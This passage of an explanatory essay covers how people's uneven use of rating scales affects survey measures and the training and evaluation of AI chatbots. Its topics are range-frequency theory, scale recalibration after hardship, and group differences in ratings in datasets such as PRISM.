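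*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* goes further and disputes the effect itself. In three large international datasets, people in richer countries placed themselves higher on the social scale than people in poorer countries. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, the national averages should have been about equal. The paper concludes that "middle class" means much the same to most people everywhere. Its results rule out a complete reference-group effect, but Heine and colleagues expected only a partial one, with people relying on both comparison and introspection. A partial effect would shrink the differences between countries without removing them. Some people also compare themselves with foreigners. Becchetti and Castriota (2011) found in European surveys covering 30 years that comparisons with the richest countries had increasingly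 lowered people's life satisfaction.

Heine and colleagues thought that reference points might distort answers about life satisfaction less than answers about personality, because people can judge their satisfaction by looking inward. The same may be true when users are asked how pleased they are with a chatbot's answer, but they need something to compare the answer with if they are asked how good it is.

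### Good and poor runs of answers

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965 to explain how the other items a person has seen affect the score of the next one. The theory combines two tendencies. People spread the scale evenly between the worst and the best item they have in mind, and they also try to use each point on the scale about equally often. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives the formulas:

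range value R = (item − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

frequency value F = (rank − 1) ÷ (number of items − 1)

judgment J = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Items are ranked from worst to best, and the weight w is about 0.5 in experiments. Multiplying J by 10 gives a rating from 0 to 10.

Suppose a user reads five answers from a chatbot, and an expert would give the last one 60 marks out of 100. The user's rating of that answer depends on the other four:

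| Expert's marks for the other four answers | R | F | User's rating of the last answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
| 20, 80, 90, 100 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| 50, 80, 90, 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The first two rows have the same worst and best answers, so the range value does not change. The rating falls by 2.5 points because the rated answer drops from second best to second worst. The third row has no really bad answer to make the rated answer look better, so the rating falls again.

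The theory also predicts a smaller gap between average ratings than range alone would produce. If users went by range alone, the five answers in the first row would average 3.75 and those in the second row 6.25. But frequency values always average 0.5, however good the answers are, so with equal weights the averages become 4.4 and 5.6, which halves the gap. If two groups had seen different ranges of quality, the gap could disappear entirely. A group that had seen only answers worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 would give the same average rating as a group that had seen only answers worth 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The first group would give an answer worth 50 a rating of 10, and the second would give it a 0.

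Real users rate with more experience than five answers provide, so effects this large are unlikely outside an experiment. But studies of pay have found the same basic pattern. In *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023) varied what other people earned for the same work and asked how satisfying various salaries would be. The results contradicted four of the six theories they tested, but not range-frequency theory or a theory in which people compare a salary with a few examples that come to mind.

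The order of the items also affects ratings. In *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, Unkelbach (2014) says that judges tend to rate good performances lower and bad ones higher when they come early in a series. Unkelbach attributes this to judges still working out how to match what they see to the points on the scale. A new user's first few ratings may therefore be a poor guide to that user's later ones.

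Researchers disagree about whether the surrounding items change how people feel or only the number they give. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) asked for judgments based on two exam scores and varied the spread of total scores that people saw. The judgments changed in a way consistent with people forming the same impressions but turning them into numbers differently. Parducci uses the theory as a measure of pleasure itself. In a computer game he designed, players choose where an imaginary door-to-door salesman will work and win points for his pleasure, which the program calculates from the distribution of his daily earnings. Both views could be right in different settings. Someone judging a stranger's exam scores has little to feel about them, but someone who gets a smaller raise than a colleague may really be upset.

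### Three changes after hardship

Suppose a man rates his quality of life at 70 out of 100. He develops a lung disease and his rating falls to 50, but two years later it is back at 70, although his lungs have not improved. He may feel better because he has grown used to being short of breath and has found new things to enjoy. He may want or expect less, so that being unable to walk in the hills no longer lowers his rating. The third possibility is scale recalibration, in which his quality of life has not improved but he now gives 70 to what he would once have rated 50.

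Feeling better and wanting less often go together, since a person who gives up an impossible hope may also stop being disappointed. But a person can also want less without feeling better. The man might enjoy his days no more than he did just after the diagnosis and still report a 70 because his life now meets his lower expectations.

Medical researchers often use "response shift" for a change in what a question about well-being means to a patient. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are They Really That Happy?*, quote the usual definition, which covers changes in a patient's internal standards, values, or understanding of "quality of life". They object that this definition mixes real improvement with measurement error. A woman who becomes disabled and comes to care less about sport and more about her spiritual life may truly be happier. Another woman may only have changed her idea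 of what counts as 70 out of 100, but the definition covers both cases.

A patient's comments can reveal a change in reference point. McClimans and colleagues (2012) described a man who was asked, early in his chemotherapy, whether he was limited in his hobbies. He said that gardening had become very difficult, and chose "quite a bit". Four weeks later, when he could no longer garden at all and had taken up reading, he chose "a little". His answers suggest an improvement, though he had lost the hobby he evidently preferred. He may have come to enjoy reading just as much, but the two answers can't show whether he did.

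### Tests for scale recalibration

Lacey and colleagues looked for recalibration by comparing ratings with rankings. They recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life with each of 23 conditions, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale where 0 was no better than death and 100 was ideal. They also rated short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes.

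If patients had simply started giving higher numbers, they would have rated everything higher, including dandruff and an unpleasant commute, and their own disease would have kept its place in the order. If they saw their own disease differently, it alone should have moved up.

The results matched the second prediction. Patients rated their own disease higher than healthy people did, and also ranked it higher among the 25 conditions. The difference in ratings was clear for diabetes but only marginal for lung disease. Patients rated the other group's disease about the same as healthy people did. For example, people with diabetes gave lung disease an average of 54.8, and healthy people gave it 54.4. All three groups had about the same average rating across the whole list, and in each group the typical gap between a person's highest and lowest ratings was about 85 points.

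Patients with lung disease rated their current quality of life at 73.0 and those with diabetes at 78.5, both below the 82.7 that healthy people gave their own. But the 115 lung patients who said that their condition was like the one described rated their lives at 72.3, about 18 points higher than healthy people rated the described condition. Part of that gap may come from the question, because patients were rating their whole lives, while the description mentioned only shortness of breath.

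The study is good evidence against a general shift in how patients use numbers, but weaker evidence against a shift that affects only how they rate their own illness. The researchers derived the rankings from the ratings, although they then showed people the resulting order and let them change it. A patient who rated lung disease as "good, for someone with bad lungs" would have raised both its rating and its rank. The design also cannot separate feeling better from wanting less, since both would move the disease up the list. And because the study compared different people at one time, it did not track how anyone's scale changed.

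There is evidence of the narrower kind of shift in health ratings. Lacey and colleagues cite an experiment by Ubel and others in which older adults scored their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the form said only "perfect health", they apparently did not picture a 20-year-old. If people move the top of the scale down as they age, their scores can stay level while their health gets worse.

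Many studies of response shift use a "then-test", in which people look back and rate their earlier state again by today's standards. Say a patient gives 5 before treatment and 5 after it, but now rates the earlier state as a 3:

change on today's scale = score now − earlier state rated today = 5 − 3 = 2

recalibration = earlier state rated today − score given at the time = 3 − 5 = −2

The raw scores show no change because the two cancel out.

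Stillman and colleagues (2015) studied Tongans who had entered a lottery for visas to New Zealand. Two to five years later, they asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ten-step ladder from poorest to richest. The winners who had moved typically earned much more, yet they placed themselves no higher than the losers did. They also placed their former lives in Tonga 0.75 of a step below their present ones. Their neighbors in New Zealand were richer than their neighbors in Tonga, so the new reference group may have raised the level of wealth they associated with each step.

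The then-test relies on people remembering their earlier state accurately. Ross (1989) gave students a study skills course that did not improve their skills. Afterward, the students rated themselves about the same as before but remembered starting out worse, presumably because they expected a course to help. A then-test would have falsely indicated both an improvement and a recalibration. Schwartz and colleagues (2006) pooled 19 studies of response shift and found generally small effects that did not all go in the same direction.

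### Changing scales or faulty memories?

Mark Fabian, a well-being researcher at the University of Warwick, argues that people commonly recalibrate the scale in surveys of life satisfaction, which he calls "scale norming". They do this partly because the scale has a maximum, even though their lives can keep improving. A woman who reports an 8 in a good year may have an even better year and realize that few higher scores are left. She may then report 8 again, using it to mean a higher level of satisfaction than before. If many people do this, a country's average could stay near 8 while its people become more satisfied.

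The British Household Panel Survey asked the same people every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7, and to say whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year earlier. According to Fabian, answers to the two questions correlate at only 0.22. A low correlation would be natural even if nobody had changed how they used the scale, since someone can be very satisfied without having become more so. Contradictory answers are stronger evidence of such a change. By the figures in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?* (Prati and Senik, 2020), people gave the same score as the year before in 46% of cases, and in well over a third of those cases they said they had become either more satisfied or less satisfied.

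Prati and Senik argue that people misremember their past satisfaction. They analyzed about 112,000 pairs of yearly answers from the same survey and found that the change people reported matched the change in their scores less than half the time. Satisfied people tended to report improvements that their scores did not show, and dissatisfied people tended to report declines. Among those who gave a 6 two years in a row but said that their satisfaction had changed, 91% said that it had risen. Prati and Senik interpret this to mean that people who feel good now conclude that they must feel better than they used to. In the published version, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, they found the same asymmetry in surveys of more than 60,000 adults from four countries.

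Random error would not produce such a pattern, but the scale's fixed endpoints might produce some of it, because people near the top have little room to report an improvement and people near the bottom have little room to report a decline. Prati and Senik acknowledge that the scale could hide small changes, but argue that its features can't fully explain the pattern.

To get around the problem of memory, Fabian asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to recall their satisfaction in two ways. They drew a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, and they gave two scores, one for now and one they would have given ten years ago. In 13.6% of cases, the line moved a long way while the scores barely changed, or the line and the scores went in opposite directions. Fabian concludes that poor memory can't easily explain the mismatch, because it should affect the line and the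 scores alike. The result is still weak evidence of recalibration. Some people may have been careless, and each person answered on a single day, so the study has no scores from different years to compare. Fabian accepts that the study can't prove that the points on anyone's scale changed their meaning.

A better test is to see which measure more closely follows events in people's lives. Prati later ran this test with Caspar Kaiser in *Why you should measure subjective changes* (2025), using events such as divorce, job loss and changes in income to predict both people's direct reports of change and the differences between their yearly scores. In the British survey, the events explained more than 5% of the variation in direct reports, over ten times the share they explained for the yearly differences. In a new panel of 1,006 people, the ratio was about four to one.

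Direct reports track events much better than the scores do, which we would not expect if the reports were mostly faulty memory. This supports Fabian's view that yearly scores miss real changes, although rounding to a few points and passing moods could also hide those changes without any recalibration. Direct reports can also reflect what people expect to have happened. Someone who has just divorced may say that life has become worse because divorce is supposed to make it worse, much as Ross's students assumed that their course had worked. Memory errors and changing scales probably both contribute to the gap between reports and scores, but no one has worked out how much each does.

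Long interviews may help show how people arrive at a satisfaction rating. In *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used such interviews to challenge standard assumptions about the scales, including the assumption that people treat the steps between points as equal.

### A health answer rated 9 out of 10

This invented case shows why these distinctions matter for AI. Rosa lives a day's journey from the nearest doctor. She asks a chatbot about a pain in her side and gets a mediocre answer. What it says is correct, but it is vague and leaves out the symptoms that should send her to a hospital. She rates it 9 out of 10. Karl, who can see his doctor this week, asks the same question, gets the same answer, and rates it 6.

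Rosa may have learned more from the chatbot's answer than Karl did, because without it she would have had to rely on a neighbor's guess. Her 9 would then fairly reflect how much the answer helped her, but not how good it was. If she also compares it with the advice that people around her usually get, range-frequency theory predicts a high score even for a mediocre answer.

Years without a doctor may also have changed her. If she has come to feel better about her situation, she may worry less about unexplained pains, and a vague answer may be enough to reassure her. Her satisfaction is then real, but it comes more from her calm than from the chatbot. If she has come to want less, she may no longer hope to find out what is wrong with her, and the answer gives her all she wants. A developer who relied on her rating would see no need to improve the chatbot's answer, though she would benefit greatly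 from a better one. Whether satisfaction that depends on lowered hopes should count as welfare is a moral question that can't be settled from her rating. If she has recalibrated the scale, she may be no more pleased than Karl, and her 9 means the same as his 6.

A developer could borrow the method of Lacey and colleagues and ask both users to rate the answer along with a list of everyday experiences, such as a good meal or a late bus. The developer could also ask them, before they see the answer, what they hope to learn from it. If only one of the three changes were at work, the results should look like this:

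| What has changed for Rosa | Where she ranks the answer | What she hopes for beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| She feels better about her situation | Higher than Karl does | About as much as Karl |
| She wants less | Higher than Karl does | Less than Karl |
| She uses the whole scale differently | About where Karl does | About as much as Karl |

In practice, the results would be harder to interpret. Rosa would also rank the answer higher if it had helped her more, so the developer would need to find out what she could have done without it. If she had changed her standards only for medical advice, the developer would wrongly conclude from the ranking that she was more pleased than Karl. Showing her a doctor's answer to the same question would not help much, because her rating of the chatbot would probably fall whichever explanation was right.

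The developer would also need a clinician to check the answer, because Rosa can't mark it down for leaving out warning signs she has never heard of.

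## How does uneven scale use distort a trained model or an evaluation?

A developer combines Rosa's 9 and Karl's 6 with millions of other scores in an average or a training set. The differences that shifters introduce often cancel out in the total, but those from stretchers don't, and they give some raters more influence than others.

### Shifters cancel and stretchers act as votes

Suppose every rater scores two options, X and Y, which could be two answers, two styles of answer or two versions of a chatbot. If w is a rater's underlying satisfaction with an option, the straight-line reporting function gives

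report on X = a + b × w(X)

report on Y = a + b × w(Y)

where b is the rater's stretcher and a is a constant that contains the shifter. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

report on X − report on Y = b × (w(X) − w(Y))

The constant has gone. A rater who adds two points to everything adds them to both options, so generosity has no effect on which one comes out ahead. The stretcher remains and multiplies the rater's true preference. Across all raters,

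average reported gap = average of (stretcher × true gap)

A rater with a stretcher of 2 moves the result as much as four raters who feel just as strongly but have a stretcher of 0.5. People who spread their scores widely therefore have more influence, whether or not they care more about the outcome.

The same average also splits into two parts:

average reported gap = average stretcher × average true gap + covariance of stretcher and true gap

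Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The first part always favours the better option, because the stretch factors are positive. Only the covariance can reverse the ranking, which happens when raters who spread their scores widely prefer the worse option strongly enough.

Benjamin and colleagues derive a similar term for the average score of a single item. In their survey of about 3,350 online workers, people with larger stretchers, who use more of the scale to express the same differences in satisfaction, tended to be less satisfied. Their low scores pulled down the raw averages, which understated average satisfaction in almost every case.

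### Two groups and two styles of answer

Suppose two equally large groups of users, A and B, try a chatbot's answers in two styles. Group A prefers the brisk style X, and group B prefers the more patient style Y. When their satisfaction is w, members of A report 2w − 5 and members of B report 0.5w + 3.

| | Style X | Style Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, true satisfaction | 6 | 5 |
| Group B, true satisfaction | 5 | 6.5 |
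| **True average** | **5.5** | **5.75** |
| Group A, reported | 7 | 5 |
| Group B, reported | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| **Reported average** | **6.25** | **5.625** |

Style Y produces more satisfaction in total, because B gains 1.5 points from it and A loses only 1. In the reported ratings, however, A's loss appears as 2 points and B's gain as 0.75. The raw average therefore favors X, and a developer who relies on that average will choose the style that leaves users less satisfied overall.

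Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would make the result more precise, but it would still be wrong. Changing the mix would help only if the change were large. Style Y is truly better whenever B makes up more than 40% of users, but it wins on raw scores only when B makes up more than about 73% of raters.

A group's influence also depends on how often its members give ratings. If people in A rated twice as often as people in B, each of them would have eight times the influence for the same strength of feeling, because the extra ratings would double the fourfold effect of the stretcher. Developers can control how many ratings they use from each group. *CharacterFlywheel* describes how Meta engineers balanced their training conversations by region and language and capped each character's share at 3%. Such limits control how many conversations each group contributes, but they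 don't change the stretchers.

The stretchers in this example are extreme for whole groups. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have a stretcher between 0.4 and 1.6, and that demographic characteristics explain only 14% of the variation. On those figures, two groups that differ by a typical amount might average about 1.1 and 0.9. Choosing by the raw average would then give the wrong option only in close cases, where one group's total gain exceeds the other's total loss by less than about 22%. All their respondents lived in the United States, so groups in different countries could differ more.

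Most of the variation is between individuals, and it can bias a result in the same way if people who spread their scores widely happen to share a taste. When Benjamin and colleagues measured the same people again, typically seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the variation in stretchers (how widely each person spreads their scores) had persisted. Repeating a survey therefore gives extra weight to much the same people.

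Calling Y the better style assumes that one person's satisfaction can offset another's, which is a moral assumption as well as a technical one. A developer who cared most about the worse-off group would consider the styles equally good, since each leaves one group with an actual satisfaction of 5. But X would look better to that developer in the reported scores, where the lowest is 5.5 under X and 5 under Y.

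### Two groups that get unequal service

Shifters matter again when a developer compares different people's scores. Suppose group C gets 4 points of satisfaction from a chatbot and group D gets 7, but members of C report two points more than they feel, while members of D report accurately. The scores are 6 and 7, so a real gap of 3 points appears as a gap of 1. Group C looks nearly as satisfied as group D, and a developer with money to fix only one problem will probably spend it on a different one.

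If the developer does try to help C and stops when the two scores are equal, C's true satisfaction will have risen only to 5, still 2 points behind the other group's. The change in C's score does measure its own progress correctly, because its old and new ratings both include the same two extra points.

Stretchers cause a worse problem, because the size of the error depends on how good the service is. If groups A and B both got service worth 4, A would report 3 and B would report 5. If both got service worth 7, A would report 9 and B would report 6.5. If both got service worth about 5.3, they would give the same rating, and a developer who tested them only at that level would wrongly conclude that they used the scale in the same way.

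Benjamin and colleagues found a pattern like this when they asked people to rate identical pictures and invented cases. Many demographic groups gave similar scores to items that averaged about 70 out of 100, but their scores diverged for items that averaged about 55. So correcting for scale use made little difference to the link between demographics and life satisfaction, which averaged about 70, but changed several results for anxiety, which averaged about 55. Groups rating AI might use the scale similarly at some other level, or at none, so a developer can't assume that high average scores make the gaps between groups trustworthy.

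### Training on raw scores

The simplest way to train a reward model on graded ratings is regression, which adjusts the model until its predictions are as close as possible to the scores. If closeness is measured by squared error, the best prediction for each kind of answer is its average score. For the two styles above, those averages are 6.25 and 5.625. The reward model therefore learns to score X higher, and the AI system then learns to write in that style.

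These two numbers don't match the ratings of either group, since group A gave the styles 7 and 5 and group B gave them 5.5 and 6.25. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) raises this objection to the standard practice of pooling everyone's scores, arguing that the resulting reward model fits an average rater who does not correspond to any actual annotator.

In the example, everyone scored both styles. Real users mostly score answers to their own questions, so the shifters no longer cancel. Suppose X and Y are equally good and everyone's true satisfaction with both is 6. Some raters report two points high, and they supply 80% of the ratings of X but only 20% of the ratings of Y. The average score is then 7.6 for X and 6.4 for Y. A reward model trained on these scores learns to favor X by 1.2 points, even though no rater prefers it. Shifters cancel only if each rater scores every option or each option gets the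 same mix of raters.

Standard tests can miss these problems. Raj notes that shifting or stretching one rater's scores doesn't change how that rater's answers are ranked. A test that counts how often a reward model picks the answer the rater preferred will therefore give the same result with or without the distortion. The distortion does harm when the size of a reward matters, as it does in common training methods, or when a developer adds up scores for several qualities.

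The size of a reward matters in the last step of training because it decides how far the system moves. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the ideal outcome when developers penalize drift from the starting model:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ τ)

Here τ is the strength of the penalty. Adding 2 to the reward of every answer to a question doesn't change their probabilities, because these must still sum to 1, but multiplying the rewards does. Suppose a reward model can tell which group is asking from the language of the question, and has learned how much each group's reports differ between answers. Two answers start out equally likely, τ is 1, and the true gap between them is one point in both groups. The better answer becomes 7.4 times as likely as the worse one for a group with a stretcher of 2, and 1.6 times as likely for a group with a stretcher of 0.5.

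The system improves less for the second group, even though its members care just as much and their wishes don't conflict with anyone else's. This result describes the theoretical optimum of training, and a training method that rescaled the rewards for each question would weaken the effect.

Choices between two answers can also carry unequal weight. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a multiplier on the difference in reward between the answers. Annotators with a high multiplier nearly always choose the answer with the higher reward, and those with a low one choose almost at random. Ignoring these differences can bias the estimated rewards. The multiplier measures how consistently people choose, not how widely they spread their ratings, so someone who bunches scores between 5 and 7 may still have a high one.

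### Cut-offs

Some evaluations measure the share of ratings above a cut-off, such as the share of users who give a 9 or 10. Members of group B report 0.5w + 3, so even a perfectly satisfied member reports an 8 and falls short of the cut-off. A member of group A reports a 9 when true satisfaction reaches 7. The developer would therefore be tracking only group A's satisfaction.

A cut-off also stops shifters from cancelling, even when the same person rates both options. Take three raters whose true satisfaction is 7 with X and 8 with Y. All have a stretcher of 1, and they differ only in their shifters:

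| Shifter | Report on X | Report on Y | Options that count as "9 or 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8 | Neither |
| +1 | 8 | 9 | Y only |
| +2 | 9 | 10 | Both |

All three raters prefer Y by the same amount, but only the second rater's preference shows in the result. Thumbs-up ratings work in much the same way because each user has their own cut-off for pressing the button. Users who approve of everything and users who never press the button don't affect a comparison between two versions.

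The share of ratings at or above a single cut-off can mislead even if everyone uses the scale identically. Kaiser and Lepinteur prove that a difference in average scores keeps its direction under every spacing of the scale's points only if the share at or above the cut-off differs in the same direction at every cut-off. Suppose an update raises the share of 9s and 10s but also the share of 1s and 2s. Whether the average user is better off then depends on how much satisfaction separates the points at each end, and the share of 9s and 10s alone does not reveal the rise in 1s and 2s.

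Developers also apply cut-offs to reward model scores, whose overall level can be arbitrary. Comparisons between answers show only the differences between their rewards, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that the starting level can vary from one question to the next. An answer that gets a reward of 3 on one question is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that gets 1 on another.

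*CharacterFlywheel* used a cut-off of this kind to select training examples. For each prompt, the engineers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward if it passed a fixed threshold. If rewards ran higher in one kind of conversation for reasons unrelated to quality, that kind would supply too many of the examples. The paper does not report whether this happened, but it describes a closely related failure. When the engineers tried to find difficult prompts by looking for low average rewards, they selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts, because longer conversations got systematically lower rewards.

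They switched to choosing the prompts whose answers varied most in reward. This removes differences in shifters but not in stretchers. A kind of conversation with widely spread rewards would still be chosen more often, whether or not it was difficult.

### Learning who is asking

A reward model takes the whole conversation as input, which includes the answer and clues about the user. If some users approve more readily than others, the model can use those clues to predict ratings more accurately.

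*CharacterFlywheel* provides the clearest example from a working product. Approval rates differed so much between kinds of use that a model could predict approval from the kind of use instead of assessing the answer. Suppose users approve of 80% of answers in role-play and 40% in image generation, and each makes up half the data. A model that always predicts approval for role-play and disapproval for images will be right 70% of the time without assessing the answers.

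The engineers also found that their reward models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. This finding relates more closely to scale use, because someone who thanks the chatbot warmly after every message may also press thumbs-up readily. In that case, the warmth is a clue to how that person uses the scale. But it could equally reflect good earlier answers, and the finding does not separate the two explanations.

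A shortcut like this does little harm when a developer ranks several answers to the same message, because the clue raises or lowers all their scores together. It does harm when the developer compares scores from different conversations, as in an evaluation, or applies a fixed threshold to them. It also does harm if the system can produce the clue itself, for example by answering a plain question in the tone of role-play.

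The twelfth version of Meta's model illustrates the risk of relying on such scores, though it did not test this shortcut in isolation. A reward model trained on user traffic ranked the new version's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, while one trained on internal conversations did so in only 43.7%. In the live test, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. The engineers blamed general overfitting to the user traffic and now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

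Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar problem under controlled conditions. They were concerned that users often judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, may ask about obscure conditions and prefer answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their choices could learn that anyone with a medical question wants jargon.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public dataset in which some people had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, each group on its own kind of prompt. Other researchers had already added artificial judgments so that every prompt had a label for both goals. This let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the kind of prompt matched the judge's goal. When the two always matched in training, the reward models did well on new examples with the same pairing. When the pairing was reversed in the test examples, accuracy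 fell below 55%, barely better than guessing. Mixing the pairs during training helped, and so did a design that discouraged the model from encoding the judge's goal. However, the researchers knew each judge's goal, which a developer usually doesn't.

Another of their experiments suggests why a developer might not notice. They trained reward models on answers in which truthfulness and obedience to instructions were either unrelated or closely correlated. On new data like the training data, a correlation of 0.9 reduced accuracy from 69.3% to 67.6%. On data where the two qualities conflicted, it reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have missed most of this loss.

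These experiments concern what people want, not how they use a rating scale. They make it plausible that a reward model would also learn a link between who is asking and how generously they rate, but they don't show that it would.

*CharacterFlywheel*'s evidence is about kinds of use, so extending it to cultural groups is an inference. It holds only if groups approve of the same answers at different rates, their messages reveal which group they belong to, and the reward model uses that information. Language, spelling and choice of topic make the second condition very likely. A developer could test the third by rewording a question as members of another group would ask it, keeping the answer fixed, and checking whether the reward changes.

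If all three held, a difference in scale use could lead to a difference in service. Answers to a group that approves sparingly would get low rewards however good they were. Fewer of the group's conversations would pass the threshold for training, so the system would have less chance to learn what that group needs.

### When the differences do no harm

Differences in scale use cannot reverse a result on which everyone agrees. If every rater truly prefers Y, every reported gap favors Y, because each rater's scale multiplies the true gap by a positive number, and so the average gap favors Y too. The result can also hold when people within a group disagree. Kaiser and Lepinteur's test assumes that everyone uses the scale the same way, but a developer can apply it to one group at a time. If Y leads at every cut-off within each group, and people in the same group use the scale the same way, then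 differences between the groups' scales cannot put X ahead, apart from anything hidden by rounding to whole points.

When groups disagree, randomly assigning the users in each group to one version or the other still shows which version that group prefers, as long as scale use within the group is unrelated to who benefits and the new version does not change it. In the earlier example, such a test would show X ahead by 2 points in group A and Y ahead by 0.75 points in group B, and both directions are correct. The developer needs to know how each group uses the scale only to decide whether A's preference outweighs B's. If the chatbot can answer each group in the style it prefers, the developer does not have to make that decision.

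Measures of behavior also weight users unevenly. Meta's live tests randomly assigned users to versions and measured engagement, including the average amount of activity among active users. If everyone's activity rises by a tenth, someone who sends 100 messages a week adds ten messages to the total, while someone who sends ten adds one.

For training data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly allocating questions and answers across a representative population as the gold standard. The questions and answers people rate then don't depend on who they are, but people end up judging answers to questions they never asked. Someone with a doctor nearby might rate the answer about Rosa's pain, but that rating would not show how much the answer was worth to Rosa.

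Scale differences are also harmless when they are unrelated to what the developer is comparing. Suppose half of each group in the example had a stretcher of 2 and the other half 0.5. Some people would still influence the result more than others, but neither group would gain influence, because the average stretcher would be 1.25 in both. The reported gap would average 1.25 points in favor of X in group A and 1.875 in favor of Y in group B, so Y would win, as it should.

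How people use a rating scale may be related to how satisfied they are or what they prefer. Benjamin and colleagues found that people with larger stretchers, meaning those who spread their answers over more of the scale, were less satisfied. People with less education tend to use the end points of scales more, and if they also prefer plainer explanations, a raw average will overstate how much satisfaction plain explanations bring.

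## Do ratings of AI systems show such group differences?

Groups of raters score the same AI output differently. In the data published so far, most of these differences appear on some questions and not others, which doesn't look like a general habit of rating high or low. Individuals also differ far more than groups do. The evidence about countries is weakest, because the broadest study recruited only English speakers.

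### A slider without numbers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then talked with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn. Each score is linked to an identifier for the rater and a detailed profile, so researchers can look for rating habits that persist across a person's conversations.

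Kirk and colleagues chose scores over simple choices partly because scores show how strongly someone prefers an answer. They concede that scores have "less interpersonal comparability" than rankings, so when they compared regions, they counted how often each model outscored another in the same person's ratings. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

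A person's tendency to score everything higher or lower cancels out in these comparisons. How widely people spread their scores still has some effect, because the method treats close scores as ties and people who bunch their scores together have more ties. Chance is probably a bigger problem. Kirk and colleagues found that random samples of 100 people gave quite different rankings, so some of the differences in rankings between regions may be due to chance.

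People seem to disagree about the answers themselves. In the US sample, even the most popular model came first in only 45% of the conversations that included it. Differences in scale use cannot explain that, since they leave each person's ranking unchanged.

### Do region and education predict scale use?

Raj used PRISM to estimate how each of 1,394 participants used the slider. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences predicted how good each answer was, and a straight line turned that prediction into the participant's score:

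score = offset + slope × predicted quality

The offset shifts a participant's ratings up or down, and the slope stretches or compresses them. Raj also pulled the estimates toward the average, most strongly for people with few ratings. The offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100. If the offsets follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen participants would typically score equally good answers about 12 points apart.

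Raj then tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the offsets or the slopes. Because twelve tests could easily produce an apparent link by chance, Raj set a stricter standard of evidence for each one. Only the link between gender and the offset met it, and gender explained just 1.8% of the variance. With equal numbers of men and women, this corresponds to an average gap of roughly 3 points. Neither region nor education had a reliable effect. The education result is surprising because survey researchers have consistently linked education to extreme responding.

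A regional gap can matter even if it explains little of the variance. If one region supplied a tenth of the raters, and they scored everything 3 points higher than everyone else, the gap would explain less than 1% of the variance in offsets, and a strict test on 1,394 people would probably miss it. Yet in the American patient surveys, a gap of 3 points was enough to change a doctor's ranking greatly. A regional gap of 10 points would almost certainly have shown up.

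The offsets and slopes also reflect participants' tastes, not just their scale use, because the reward model learned what participants liked on the whole. Someone who wants blunt opinions when most people want balance will give low scores to many answers that the reward model rates highly, and will end up with a flat slope despite using the whole slider. Raj reports that differences in values account for most of the variation in slopes. One participant's slope was slightly negative, which must be due to unusual tastes or chance, since nobody would take "Terrible" to mean a good rating.

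A group's tastes could cancel out its rating habits, but this is unlikely to have happened for both region and education. Raj's result is therefore reasonable evidence that neither made a large difference among the people PRISM recruited.

### Who was missing from PRISM?

Kirk and colleagues recruited everyone through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They drew samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas so that a few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Even with quotas, the sample could not include people who don't use Prolific or don't speak English.

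The researchers say the sample still leans toward white, Western and educated people. In the subset of PRISM covered by *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), 892 of 1,303 raters were white. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another dataset on values in different countries, criticizes PRISM for lacking diversity in values and leaning heavily toward the West. Nearly nine in ten PRISM participants were already somewhat or very familiar with language models.

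This kind of recruitment would tend to shrink the differences that survey researchers have found elsewhere. Harzing's collaborators found smaller gaps between countries when people answered in English. Barrington-Leigh thinks some people use only the bottom, middle and top of a numerical scale, and those people are unlikely to sign up for a 70-minute online study in English. Participants also saw no numbers on the slider, which removed the temptation to round to 0, 50 or 100. PRISM therefore provides little evidence about how someone with a basic education, using a chatbot in Swahili or Bengali, decides whether to press the thumbs-up.

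Some of the variation between participants may not reflect stable habits. For *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant typed "Hello" three times, got the same friendly reply each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

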